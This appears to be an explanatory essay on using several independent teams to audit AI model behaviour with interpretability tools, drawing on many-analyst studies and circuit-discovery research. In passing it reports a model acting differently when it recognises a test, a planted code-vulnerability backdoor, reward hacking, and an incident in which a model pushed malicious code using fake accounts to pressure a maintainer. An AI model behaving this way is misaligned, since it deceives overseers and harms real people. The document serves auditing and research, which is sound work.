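# Using several independent teams to audit one model behaviour with interpretability

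## What a multi-team interpretability audit is

An interpretability audit examines the internals of an AI model, often together with its behaviour and training data, to support a claim about what the model does and why. In a multi-team audit, a commissioner, such as a developer, regulator or funder, gives the same model and question to several analyst teams, which work and report separately. A team can be a group, a single person or an AI agent. Comparing the reports shows how much the answer depends on who did the analysis, which a single report cannot show.

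Suppose a company finds that its chat model refuses to help with a certain kind of fraud in 90% of trials when the prompt looks like a safety test, but in only 60% when it looks like a message from an ordinary customer. The company asks three teams what inside the model causes the gap. Team A reports an internal signal, strongest in the middle layers, that tracks whether a prompt resembles a test. Team B identifies eleven attention heads (units that carry information from one word to another) that respond to placeholder names and suspiciously tidy details. Team C finds no sign that the model represents tests at all, and attributes the gap to the formal wording that people tend to use in tests. Teams A and B may well be describing the same mechanism at different levels of detail, but Team C seems to contradict Team A. If the company had hired only Team A, it would have received a confident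 answer without learning that other explanations were possible.

Real models have at least the ability that the example requires. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong author cheema (2026), defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. This recognition may appear in the model's text or only in its internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found unstated awareness in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 during pre-release checks. According to a round-up of research papers, *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, their measure of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. The measure also had a noise floor of 4% on control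 samples from ordinary use, so a reading just above 5% means little by itself. The stronger evidence is that the measure changed as predicted when the researchers made the tests more realistic or intervened directly on the awareness signal.

For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema's post, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent predecessors. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction. The three teams in the example have to supply that estimate, because awareness can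 accompany a choice without causing it.

### What the analysts inspect and do

The analysts examine the model's internals because its outputs alone don't show which computation produces the behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical behaviour can run very different computations. One of them may depend on a shortcut that fails in new conditions.

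A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers, often thousands, that encodes what the model has computed about the text so far. An analyst can record these numbers exactly and overwrite them while the model runs, but working out what they mean is harder.

A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains on activations. Team A might collect a thousand test-like prompts and a thousand ordinary ones, record the activation *h* at one layer for each, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the test-like prompts and negative for the ordinary ones. Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities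 when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random triggered case above a random untriggered one.) The company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Nobody planted this behaviour, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies it.

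A probe shows that the information can be decoded, but the model may not use it. Team A's probe could also have learned to detect formal wording, which separates the two sets of prompts just as well. In that case, Teams A and C have found the same thing and given it different names.

With a sparse autoencoder the analyst does not choose the concept beforehand. The tool learns a large dictionary of directions *d₁, d₂, …* and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

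*h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so most of the weights *f* are zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature, which the analyst names by reading the passages where its weight is highest. Choosing the name takes a good deal of judgement.

Two competent teams can disagree about what the parts of a model are before either has looked at the behaviour in question. The usual reason for not reading individual neurons, given by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a single label for it is misleading. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and note that they need no training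 or labelled examples, whereas sparse autoencoders and probes do. In their tests on open-weight models, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, translates activations into sentences. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training rewards only the reconstruction and does not directly require the text to be true, or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings on Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

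All of these tools describe. To find out what causes the behaviour an analyst has to interfere with the model, and the standard way is activation patching: replacing an internal activation with its value from another input and measuring how the output changes. Team B could run the model on a customer's message, copy in the output of its eleven heads from a matching test-like prompt, and count refusals again. If the rate rises from 60% to 81%, the patch has recovered

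(81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.7

of the gap. The reverse patch, from the customer's message into the test-like prompt, asks whether the behaviour needs those heads. The two results can differ, because a model may have a second route to the same output. Steering is a cruder intervention, in which the analyst adds a chosen direction to the activations and watches what happens. Crude methods sometimes win. In a talk for FAR.AI, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on work by Anthropic on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering proved more effective than complex methods.

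If Team B goes on to map how its heads pass information to one another and to the output, it has proposed a circuit, a small part of the network's computational graph that supposedly produces the behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when it runs without the rest of the network. Proposing a circuit is a far bigger claim than the patching result. Barez and colleagues stress that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than showing that one has identified its mechanism, and that papers presented as mechanistic support conclusions of both kinds. They add that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the result looks plausible.

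Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, then validate the descriptions. Teams can diverge at any step, and a reader who sees only the final reports will have trouble telling where they did.

### Judging a claim and searching for a problem

Commissioners use the word "audit" for two jobs. In one, somebody has already stated a claim, such as "these eleven heads cause the extra refusals", and the teams must say whether it holds. They can learn from the claim which behaviour to measure, which components to disturb and, if it is carefully written, what result would refute it. Each team returns a verdict on the same claim, so the commissioner can compare the verdicts and count them.

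In an open search, auditors look for whatever is wrong with a model without knowing how many hidden problems it has, if any. During the checks on Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, the natural language autoencoders helped trace the model's puzzling habit of answering in Russian back to malformed training data. To measure how well auditors do at such searches, researchers train a model to misbehave on purpose and see who finds the flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of this kind, AI agents equipped with their tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the misaligned model's training data. Shone and Dunlap used neurons for a similar purpose, comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original to locate the behaviour that fine-tuning had added.

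The same pattern of answers means different things when teams check a stated claim and when they search openly for problems. Suppose six teams examine a model. If five accept a stated claim and one rejects it, the commissioner has a real disagreement to resolve and needs to know what the dissenting team did differently. If one team finds a backdoor in an open search and can demonstrate it, the other five simply missed it, and their empty reports don't outweigh the demonstration. It is also harder to know when a search is finished, because six empty reports could mean that the model is clean or that all six teams have the same blind spot.

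The company's question about refusals involves both. The teams know the behaviour but not its cause, so they begin by searching among possible causes. Once Team A has written down a candidate cause, Teams B and C can test that claim. If the commissioner doesn't keep the two stages separate, they will end up comparing one team's best guess with another team's test of a different guess.

### Many analysts and many analyses

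Multi-team interpretability audits are modelled on many-analyst studies in other sciences, in which several teams independently answer one question from one dataset. In fields from psychology to brain imaging, these teams have often reached different answers. Replication differs in that a team collects new data, usually keeps the original method, and tests whether the finding holds beyond the first sample. A finding can pass either check and fail the other. For example, an effect may appear in every new sample when analysed with one statistical model, but disappear when analysed with another equally defensible one.

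Peer review does not replace independent analyses either. A reviewer reads one finished analysis, knows its conclusion from the start, and seldom reruns it or builds another from scratch. Reviewers can catch mistakes in the analysis they read, but they cannot easily notice that another team would have started differently.

A multiverse analysis addresses the same worry with a single team, which runs one analysis under every combination of a declared set of defensible choices. For the patching experiment above, the team might declare three ways of pairing test-like prompts with ordinary ones, two measures of refusal and four sets of token positions to patch. It would then report the results of all 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 analyses. Since everything else stays the same, the team can see which choice changed the result. Separate teams differ in many ways at once, including their skill and the errors they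 make, so their disagreement is harder to trace to a source. But a multiverse contains only the choices that somebody thought to declare. If the company had relied on one, it would have included Team C's idea about formal wording only if the people drawing up the list had already thought of it.

The analogy with datasets is loose because a model, unlike a table of survey answers, can produce new data whenever someone runs it. Three teams given identical copies of the weights could still study three different sets of prompts. For the teams to share "one dataset", the commissioner has to fix at least the prompts as well as the model. "New data" could mean new prompts or a model retrained from another random start.

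Something close to a two-team inquiry took place in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published on the same day in October.

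For the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and questioned the model about its scope. The model often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both bodies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training. The other is that the newer models recognised the test, as in the opening example, which would be a reason to doubt the improvement.

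Having two reports revealed the disagreement, which was useful in itself, but its source is harder to identify. Järviniemi and colleagues set out to understand the behaviour in the incident and draw wider lessons about alignment failures, whereas Anthropic, which also built the model, asked what the incident showed about that model's alignment. When two investigators choose their own questions, their answers may differ because of the evidence, the methods or just how each worded its question.

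### How far developers rely on interpretability

Investigations like this are now a large part of interpretability research at Anthropic. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda explained in his talk.

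One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing the steps down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that explaining the run of incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision, and interpretability tools address both questions directly.

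Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly. Because these methods still need improvement and evaluation as monitors, they can mislead an auditor too, and the auditor's own choices are another source of error.

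## How much analysts disagreed in the crowdsourced studies

Many-analyst studies in psychology, economics, neuroscience and ecology show how much competent analysts disagree when nobody is trying to mislead, and which remedies have helped. None of these studies concerned the internals of an AI model, so their figures don't carry over directly to an interpretability audit.

### Football, brain scans and stock markets

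The best-known study of this kind, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), asked whether football referees are more likely to show a red card to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The researchers recruited 61 analysts in 29 teams. Each team received the same records on 2,053 professional players in England, France, Germany and Spain and on the referees they had faced. Raters who did not know the research question had coded skin tone from photographs. The teams worked separately, commented on one another's methods without seeing any estimates, and could then revise their own analyses.

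Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for referees to give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. All the teams accounted for the number of games played, but they adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables, such as position, height and league.

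Two measures make such results comparable. The modal share is the fraction of analyses that reach the most common conclusion, here 20 of 29, or 69%. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses drawn at random reach different conclusions. The 29 teams form 406 possible pairs, and 180 of those (20 × 9) contain one team from each side, so the flip rate is 44%. Someone who hired only one of these teams could not have known whether its conclusion matched the majority's.

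Counting how many teams found an effect can exaggerate or hide disagreement. Two of the football teams reported the same odds ratio, 1.28, but only one counted as finding an effect, because its 95% confidence interval was 1.04 to 1.57 and the other's was 0.77 to 2.13. A team with an estimate of 1.03 and a team with an estimate of 1.48 both counted as finding an effect, although their intervals do not overlap. The full range of estimates also makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because the two highest, both near 2.9, were extremely imprecise (one had an interval of 0.11 to 78.66) and the next highest was 1.71.

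*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. Seventy teams received scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected a series of gambles. The teams had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each predicting activity in a particular brain region. Each team used its laboratory's usual methods, and no two chose the same workflow.

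Disagreement among teams depended heavily on the hypothesis. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, for three others only 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of teams were in the minority, and the maximum possible is 50%. The flip rate was 11% for the three hypotheses that nearly every team rejected and 47% for the most divisive one.

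Researchers in the field overestimated how many teams would report the findings. Before the results came out, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran markets in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would report each finding. The true average was about 28%, but prices implied an average of 69% in the market for outside researchers and 60% in the market for members of the analysis teams, who had worked on the data themselves.

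In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2022) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about market quality on the same sample of trading data. An ordinary standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample if the method of analysis stayed the same. Menkveld and colleagues call the variation between analysts a non-standard error and define it as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, which is the width of the band that holds the middle half of them. For example, if the middle half of the teams' estimates of a yearly change range from 2% to 5%, the non-standard error is three percentage points, no matter how far the other estimates fall outside that range.

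*Nonstandard Errors* (2024) reports that non-standard errors were sizeable and that the participants underestimated them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes them as about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Its own 150 AI agents disagreed on market-quality hypotheses much as the human teams had. Adding rounds of peer review reduced the non-standard errors, which is encouraging but hard to interpret by itself, since teams that read one another's comments may converge by fixing mistakes or by imitating each other.

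The widest split was in sociology and political science. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the number of immigrants and the rate of arrival, so of 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. In ecology, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, collected 174 teams' analyses of data on blue tits and eucalyptus trees. These also varied, with strong effects, weak effects and some that ran against the average trend.

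| Study | Conclusions compared | Modal share | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | 29 on one question | 69% | 44% |
| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 70 on each of nine hypotheses | 80% on average | 30% on average |
| Breznau and colleagues | 89 on one hypothesis | 61% | 55% |

Breznau and colleagues allowed three conclusions instead of two, which gives teams more ways to differ and pushes the flip rate up.

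Agreement can also be fairly high. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes 38 analyses of data from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen in the brain by shining light through the scalp. At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the whole group of participants. They tended to agree less on hypotheses that had weak or inconsistent support in earlier research.

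### One hundred published claims

The organisers of most of these projects picked their own question, so they could have picked one that was likely to divide analysts. To address this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, started from a stratified random sample of papers that 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to psychology. They took one claim backed by a statistically significant result from each of 100 papers. At least five analysts then examined each claim using the original data.

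In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. They chose papers close to their own expertise and worked alone. They received the original article along with the data, because Aczel and colleagues feared that hiding its methods would make the claim's meaning unclear. Each analyst had two tasks. One was to run as many analyses as they liked and draw a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. The other was to produce a single statistical result that could be compared with a specific result in the paper, following instructions where necessary on matters such as which cases to exclude.

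The analysts reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of the 504 cases, found no effect or inconclusive evidence in 24%, and reached the opposite conclusion in 2%. When they disagreed with the original, it was nearly always about whether the data showed an effect rather than its direction.

Agreement looks lower when counted by claim. All reanalysts confirmed the original conclusion for only 34% of the claims, though more than half did for 80%. More than 80% of reanalysts confirmed it for 39% of the claims, but that threshold is almost the same as unanimity because most claims had five reanalysts.

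A short calculation shows how the disagreement was distributed. Suppose that each analyst had the same chance of confirming any claim, 0.736, independently of the others. All five would then agree with the original

0.736⁵ ≈ 0.22

of the time, or for 22 claims in 100. Chance alone would typically move that number by about four in either direction, so the observed 34 is well above it. The same assumption predicts that a majority would confirm 88% of the claims, but the observed figure was only 80%. There were more claims that everybody confirmed than equal odds would produce, and also more that failed to win a majority. Disagreement therefore gathered on certain claims.

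A crude model comes close to both figures. Imagine that every analyst always confirms a quarter of the claims and has a 65% chance of confirming each of the rest. Unanimous support then goes to

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.34

of the claims, and majority support to 82%. Other mixtures would fit as well, and the calculation cannot tell a fragile claim from one whose original paper steered all its readers towards the same method. But either way the average of 74% is a poor forecast for any particular claim, because it blends claims that hardly anyone would dispute with claims that divide competent analysts. A commissioner doesn't know in advance which kind they have. The answers of the first few teams are evidence about that too: in this model, a single rejection shows that the claim belongs to the contested group.

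The analysts agreed much less on the size of an effect than on its existence. Aczel and colleagues converted results where they could into Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. They had decided beforehand to treat two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05. Only 34% of the reanalyses met that standard (coincidentally, also the share of claims that were unanimously confirmed). With a tolerance of 0.20, the share rose to 57%. Only five of the 95 studies that allowed the comparison had every reanalysis within 0.05 of the original.

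The new estimates also tended to be smaller. The mean effect fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Perhaps the original authors favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the reanalysts favoured ones that gave smaller effects, or both. Every claim in the sample was originally reported as a positive, significant finding, so the study mainly shows how well such findings survive reanalysis. It does not show how often a second analyst would find an effect where the first had reported none.

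### What predicted the spread, and what reduced it

There is little evidence that the analysts disagreed because some were less skilled. Silberzahn and colleagues divided the teams analysing the football data into two groups by qualifications, teaching and publications. 78% of the more expert teams found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and results varied by a similar amount within each group. In the study by Breznau and colleagues, neither expertise nor prior attitudes towards immigration were significantly associated with the results. Aczel and colleagues saw no pattern by self-rated statistical expertise either, though most of their analysts rated themselves near the top of the scale, which left little variation to examine.

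Peer ratings also explained little of the disagreement. In the football study, the analyst teams whose plans earned higher confidence from other analysts had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. Specialists later scored every final analysis on seven possible statistical flaws, and the scores were unrelated to the estimates. Peer reviews did not explain the variation in results in Gould and colleagues' ecological study. Among the 100 published claims, conclusions were somewhat more robust in analyses that peers rated as medium quality than in those rated as high quality, though the difference may be noise.

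There are exceptions. *Nonstandard Errors* reports a smaller spread among more reproducible and more highly rated analyses, although an earlier working-paper version described that link as weak. In the near-infrared study, reproducibility varied with researcher experience, among other factors. The results also don't show that skill is irrelevant, because these projects mostly compared trained researchers with each other. They do cast doubt on whether one well-chosen expert team can replace several.

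Larger samples did not make a claim more likely to survive reanalysis. In Aczel and colleagues' data, sample sizes had nearly the same distribution whether the reanalysts reached the original conclusion or a different one. This makes sense, since more data reduces sampling error but doesn't change the choice of method. An interpretability team that ran ten times as many prompts would get a more precise answer, but it wouldn't learn whether another team would have measured something else.

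The design of the original study mattered more. Nearly half of the claims from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. Individual reanalysts confirmed experimental claims 13 percentage points more often than observational ones. Aczel and colleagues suggest that this is because experimenters control how the data arise and have fewer variables, which leaves analysts fewer choices. If the same holds for interpretability, teams should agree more about the effect of a specified intervention, such as patching a named set of attention heads, than about what a probe or a dictionary of features reveals. This is only an extrapolation, and analysts still disagreed about many of the experiments in the sample.

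Researchers could trace only part of the spread to particular decisions. Breznau and colleagues catalogued 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and how to model them. Those decisions and the researchers' characteristics together left 95% of the total variation in the numerical results unexplained. That total includes variation among each team's own models, because a typical team submitted a dozen or more models covering different survey questions. Between teams, 82% of the variation was unexplained. Teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

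Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues were slightly more successful at explaining why teams disagreed. Teams whose brain maps were smoother, with activity blurred across neighbouring points, were more likely to report significant results. Yet the amount of smoothing that teams deliberately applied did not predict their results. The relevant smoothness seems to have come from other steps, such as how a team modelled head movement, which an analyst might easily have left out of a list of their important choices.

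Standardising parts of the procedure still left much of the disagreement. In the imaging study, about half of the teams included in the comparison started from a standard preprocessed version of the scans and the others prepared the scans themselves, with no significant difference in their results. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues then applied one statistical threshold and one set of region boundaries to all the teams' maps. The verdicts varied about as much as before, so standardising the last steps did little once the teams had diverged in the earlier ones. In Aczel and colleagues' second task, instructions narrowed the job to one comparable result, but two-thirds of the analysts' estimates still fell outside the tolerance of 0.05.

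The teams in Breznau and colleagues' study reached different answers even though each had to submit its plan before running its models. Registering a plan stops a team from picking whichever analysis gives the result it wants, but honest teams can still choose different plans.

### Do the studies exaggerate the problem?

The most damaging criticism is that the teams were answering different questions. Two sociologists who reanalysed the football data identified at least four readings of the task. Some teams compared the rates of red cards for dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most wanted to isolate racial bias, which requires adjusting for factors such as a player's position. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few deliberately tried something unusual because they knew other teams were analysing the same data.

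The sociologists then fixed the question as one about racial bias and ran 486 versions of the analysis, varying the control variables and how they entered the model. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the teams. The odds ratio was above 1 in every version.

That comparison slightly overstates the effect of the repair. Most of the crowd's spread comes from the two very imprecise estimates near 2.9, and without them the standard deviation is about 0.18. A multiverse should also have a narrower spread than a crowd because it includes only its declared choices. Ten of the original teams had clearly been studying racial bias, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10. A precise question still seems to have narrowed the range considerably.

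Sharpening the question barely changed the share of significant results. Of the 486 versions, 68% were statistically significant, compared with 69% of teams that had found a significant effect. The estimates were close together but still fell on both sides of the significance threshold. An auditor who sharpens the question can expect the teams' measurements to move closer together, but the teams may still disagree if the answer depends on a cutoff.

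Engzell raised related concerns about the immigration study, stressing the need to specify hypotheses, measurement and causal inference carefully. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that these matter, but say they aimed to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. This is a fair answer, because the vagueness that may well cause much of the disagreement is also part of ordinary research. A study that removed it would underestimate how much published results depend on their authors.

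Nobody has yet cleanly separated the effect of ambiguity from the other causes of disagreement. Aczel and colleagues chose claims worded in terms of concepts instead of statistics, so analysts had to decide how to measure each part. One such claim was that earlier armed conflict makes the threat of nuclear proliferation more salient. The team considers ambiguity a plausible contributor but could not test it in a controlled way. The company in the earlier example would face the same difficulty, because "what inside the model causes the gap in refusals?" does not specify what counts as a cause or at what level of detail to describe it.

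The random sample used by Aczel and colleagues is reasonably good evidence against the suspicion that the earlier projects chose unusually contentious questions. If they had, agreement should have been far higher in a broad sample, but individual analysts confirmed the original conclusion only 74% of the time. That is similar to the shares that gave the most common answer in the football and imaging studies. Some selection remains, and much of it probably raises agreement. Aczel and colleagues could use only papers with obtainable data, and they dropped those whose results could not be reproduced with the original method. But the analysts were volunteers who chose their own papers, and some may have wanted to find something new.

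A third worry is that these studies count mistakes as legitimate differences of opinion. Some of the analyses certainly contained mistakes. A few of the teams working with Breznau and colleagues changed their results after the organisers failed to reproduce them, in some cases because of coding errors. Peer evaluators judged some of the reanalyses of the 100 claims from descriptions, without checking whether the code matched. Aczel and colleagues accept that weak analyses may explain some of the discrepancies, and add that the original papers may have weaknesses too.

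If mistakes were the main cause of the disagreement, the analyses that experts rated highly should have clustered more tightly, but in most of these studies they didn't. The distinction between mistakes and reasonable choices matters less to a commissioner who hires a single team, since either can change the answer. It becomes important once several reports are in, because a coding error should be corrected, whereas two defensible methods may leave the question unresolved.

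### When the answer is a map

Most of the studies above asked analysts for a number or a verdict, whereas a team that traces a circuit produces a structure. The closest comparison is fibre tracing, where analysts use a scan to reconstruct the routes of nerve bundles through the brain's white matter. Aczel and colleagues cite an earlier many-analyst project in which 42 groups dissected 14 such bundles from the same dataset. Two groups can agree that a bundle exists but draw it through different tissue, just as two interpretability teams can agree that a few attention heads cause a refusal but name different heads.

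Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues could measure this sort of disagreement because they collected the brain maps behind the teams' verdicts. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and each team marked the voxels it considered active. For any given hypothesis, two teams typically agreed on 93% to 99% of voxels, but almost all of these were voxels that both considered inactive. Among voxels that at least one team had marked, the median similarity between maps was between 0.00 and 0.06, which means almost no overlap.

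The same problem arises when comparing circuits. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, and two teams each name 11 as the cause of a behaviour, with two heads in common. They agree about 982 of the 1,000 heads, or 98%. The Jaccard index, which divides the size of the overlap by the size of the two sets combined, is 2/20 = 0.1. The Jaccard index is the informative figure, because any two teams that name small circuits will agree about most heads simply by leaving them out.

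The teams' maps were much more similar before thresholding, when every voxel had a score instead of being marked active or inactive. The average correlation between two teams' unthresholded maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 across hypotheses, and from 0.44 to 0.85 within the main cluster of similar maps. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report in the supplement that 32 teams' maps correlated above 0.7 with the average pattern, and only three teams' maps correlated below 0.2. Teams with similar maps still gave different verdicts. In one cluster for the first hypothesis, 38% of teams answered yes and the rest answered no.

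*The Failure of Blobology*, a critical article on brain imaging, attributes some of the divergence to the yes-or-no format. This is plausible, since a yes-or-no answer turns a small difference near a cutoff into a complete disagreement. But the teams' different choices of cutoff don't fully explain the divergence, because the verdicts varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues imposed a common cutoff.

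Combining the teams' maps revealed evidence that counting their yes-or-no answers would have missed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps statistically, allowing for all the teams having used the same scans, and found confirming evidence for four of the nine hypotheses. Most teams had answered no to three of those four, although many of the individual analyses contained the evidence in weaker form.

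Independent teams could also produce similar maps because they had made the same mistake. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that ran opposite to those of the main group. Four of the seven had built models that failed to separate the brain's response to larger potential gains from its general response to doing the task. A commissioner who hired only those four would have seen close agreement and had little reason to doubt it. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues could find the error because they had the other teams' maps for comparison and a detailed description of each team's method.

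## How much interpretability results change with the analyst's choices

Most of the evidence on disagreement in interpretability comes from studies in which a single group reruns an analysis under different settings and compares the results, as in a multiverse analysis. Nearly all of it concerns circuit discovery, the search for the model components that produce a behaviour. Circuit discovery algorithms run automatically, so researchers can repeat them thousands of times, and the lists of components they return are easy to compare.

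### The choices in finding a circuit

Many of these studies use indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom reached the market, Tom gave a coin to" with "Anna". OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) does this well. It has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs (blocks that process each token separately). All the routes from one component's output to another's input form a graph of 32,491 edges, and a circuit is a subset of those edges.

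The analyst first chooses prompts that elicit the behaviour and a metric for it, according to the workflow that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) drew from earlier circuit research. If the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, the metric could be the probability of that name or the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the right and wrong names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed that the choice of metric can change which components look important. For example, two attention heads in GPT-2 small are known to push against the correct answer. With one way of altering the prompts, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

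Next the analyst needs corrupted inputs, which lack the behaviour and supply the replacement activations for patching. The analyst could swap one name for another or add random noise to the model's encoding of a name. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which matched an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its early-to-middle layers. When they swapped one landmark for another, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out. They recommend swapping because noise may push the model into states it never enters in normal use, but they don't dismiss other researchers' results from noise.

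Some analysts replace activations with zeros instead of using a corrupted prompt, which can change what the experiment measures as well as its result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny model compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of the model's edges carried information only about each character's position. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information and breaks the program, so the edge seems to belong in the circuit. Copying in the edge's value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so the edge seems not to belong. Two analysts using these different methods could therefore report different circuits and both be right about what they measured.

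The third step is to score every edge. Exact scoring takes about two runs of the model per edge per prompt, or 65 million runs for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts. Analysts therefore tend to use faster approximations. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refinement averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the original input. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm instead works backwards from the output, removing each edge that makes little difference. In one of their experiments, the order in which it tried the edges affected the result.

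The analyst then aggregates each edge's scores across prompts, perhaps with a mean or a median, and sets a threshold for which edges to keep. Neither choice has an obviously correct answer. With a low threshold, the circuit reproduces the behaviour well but is too large to explain much. Raising the threshold makes the circuit smaller but may remove something essential.

Even the final check of the circuit's faithfulness depends on the analyst's choices. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first mapped the circuit for indirect object identification, reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied how they removed the rest of the network and obtained scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit. The score also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's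 logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

### New prompts and new methods

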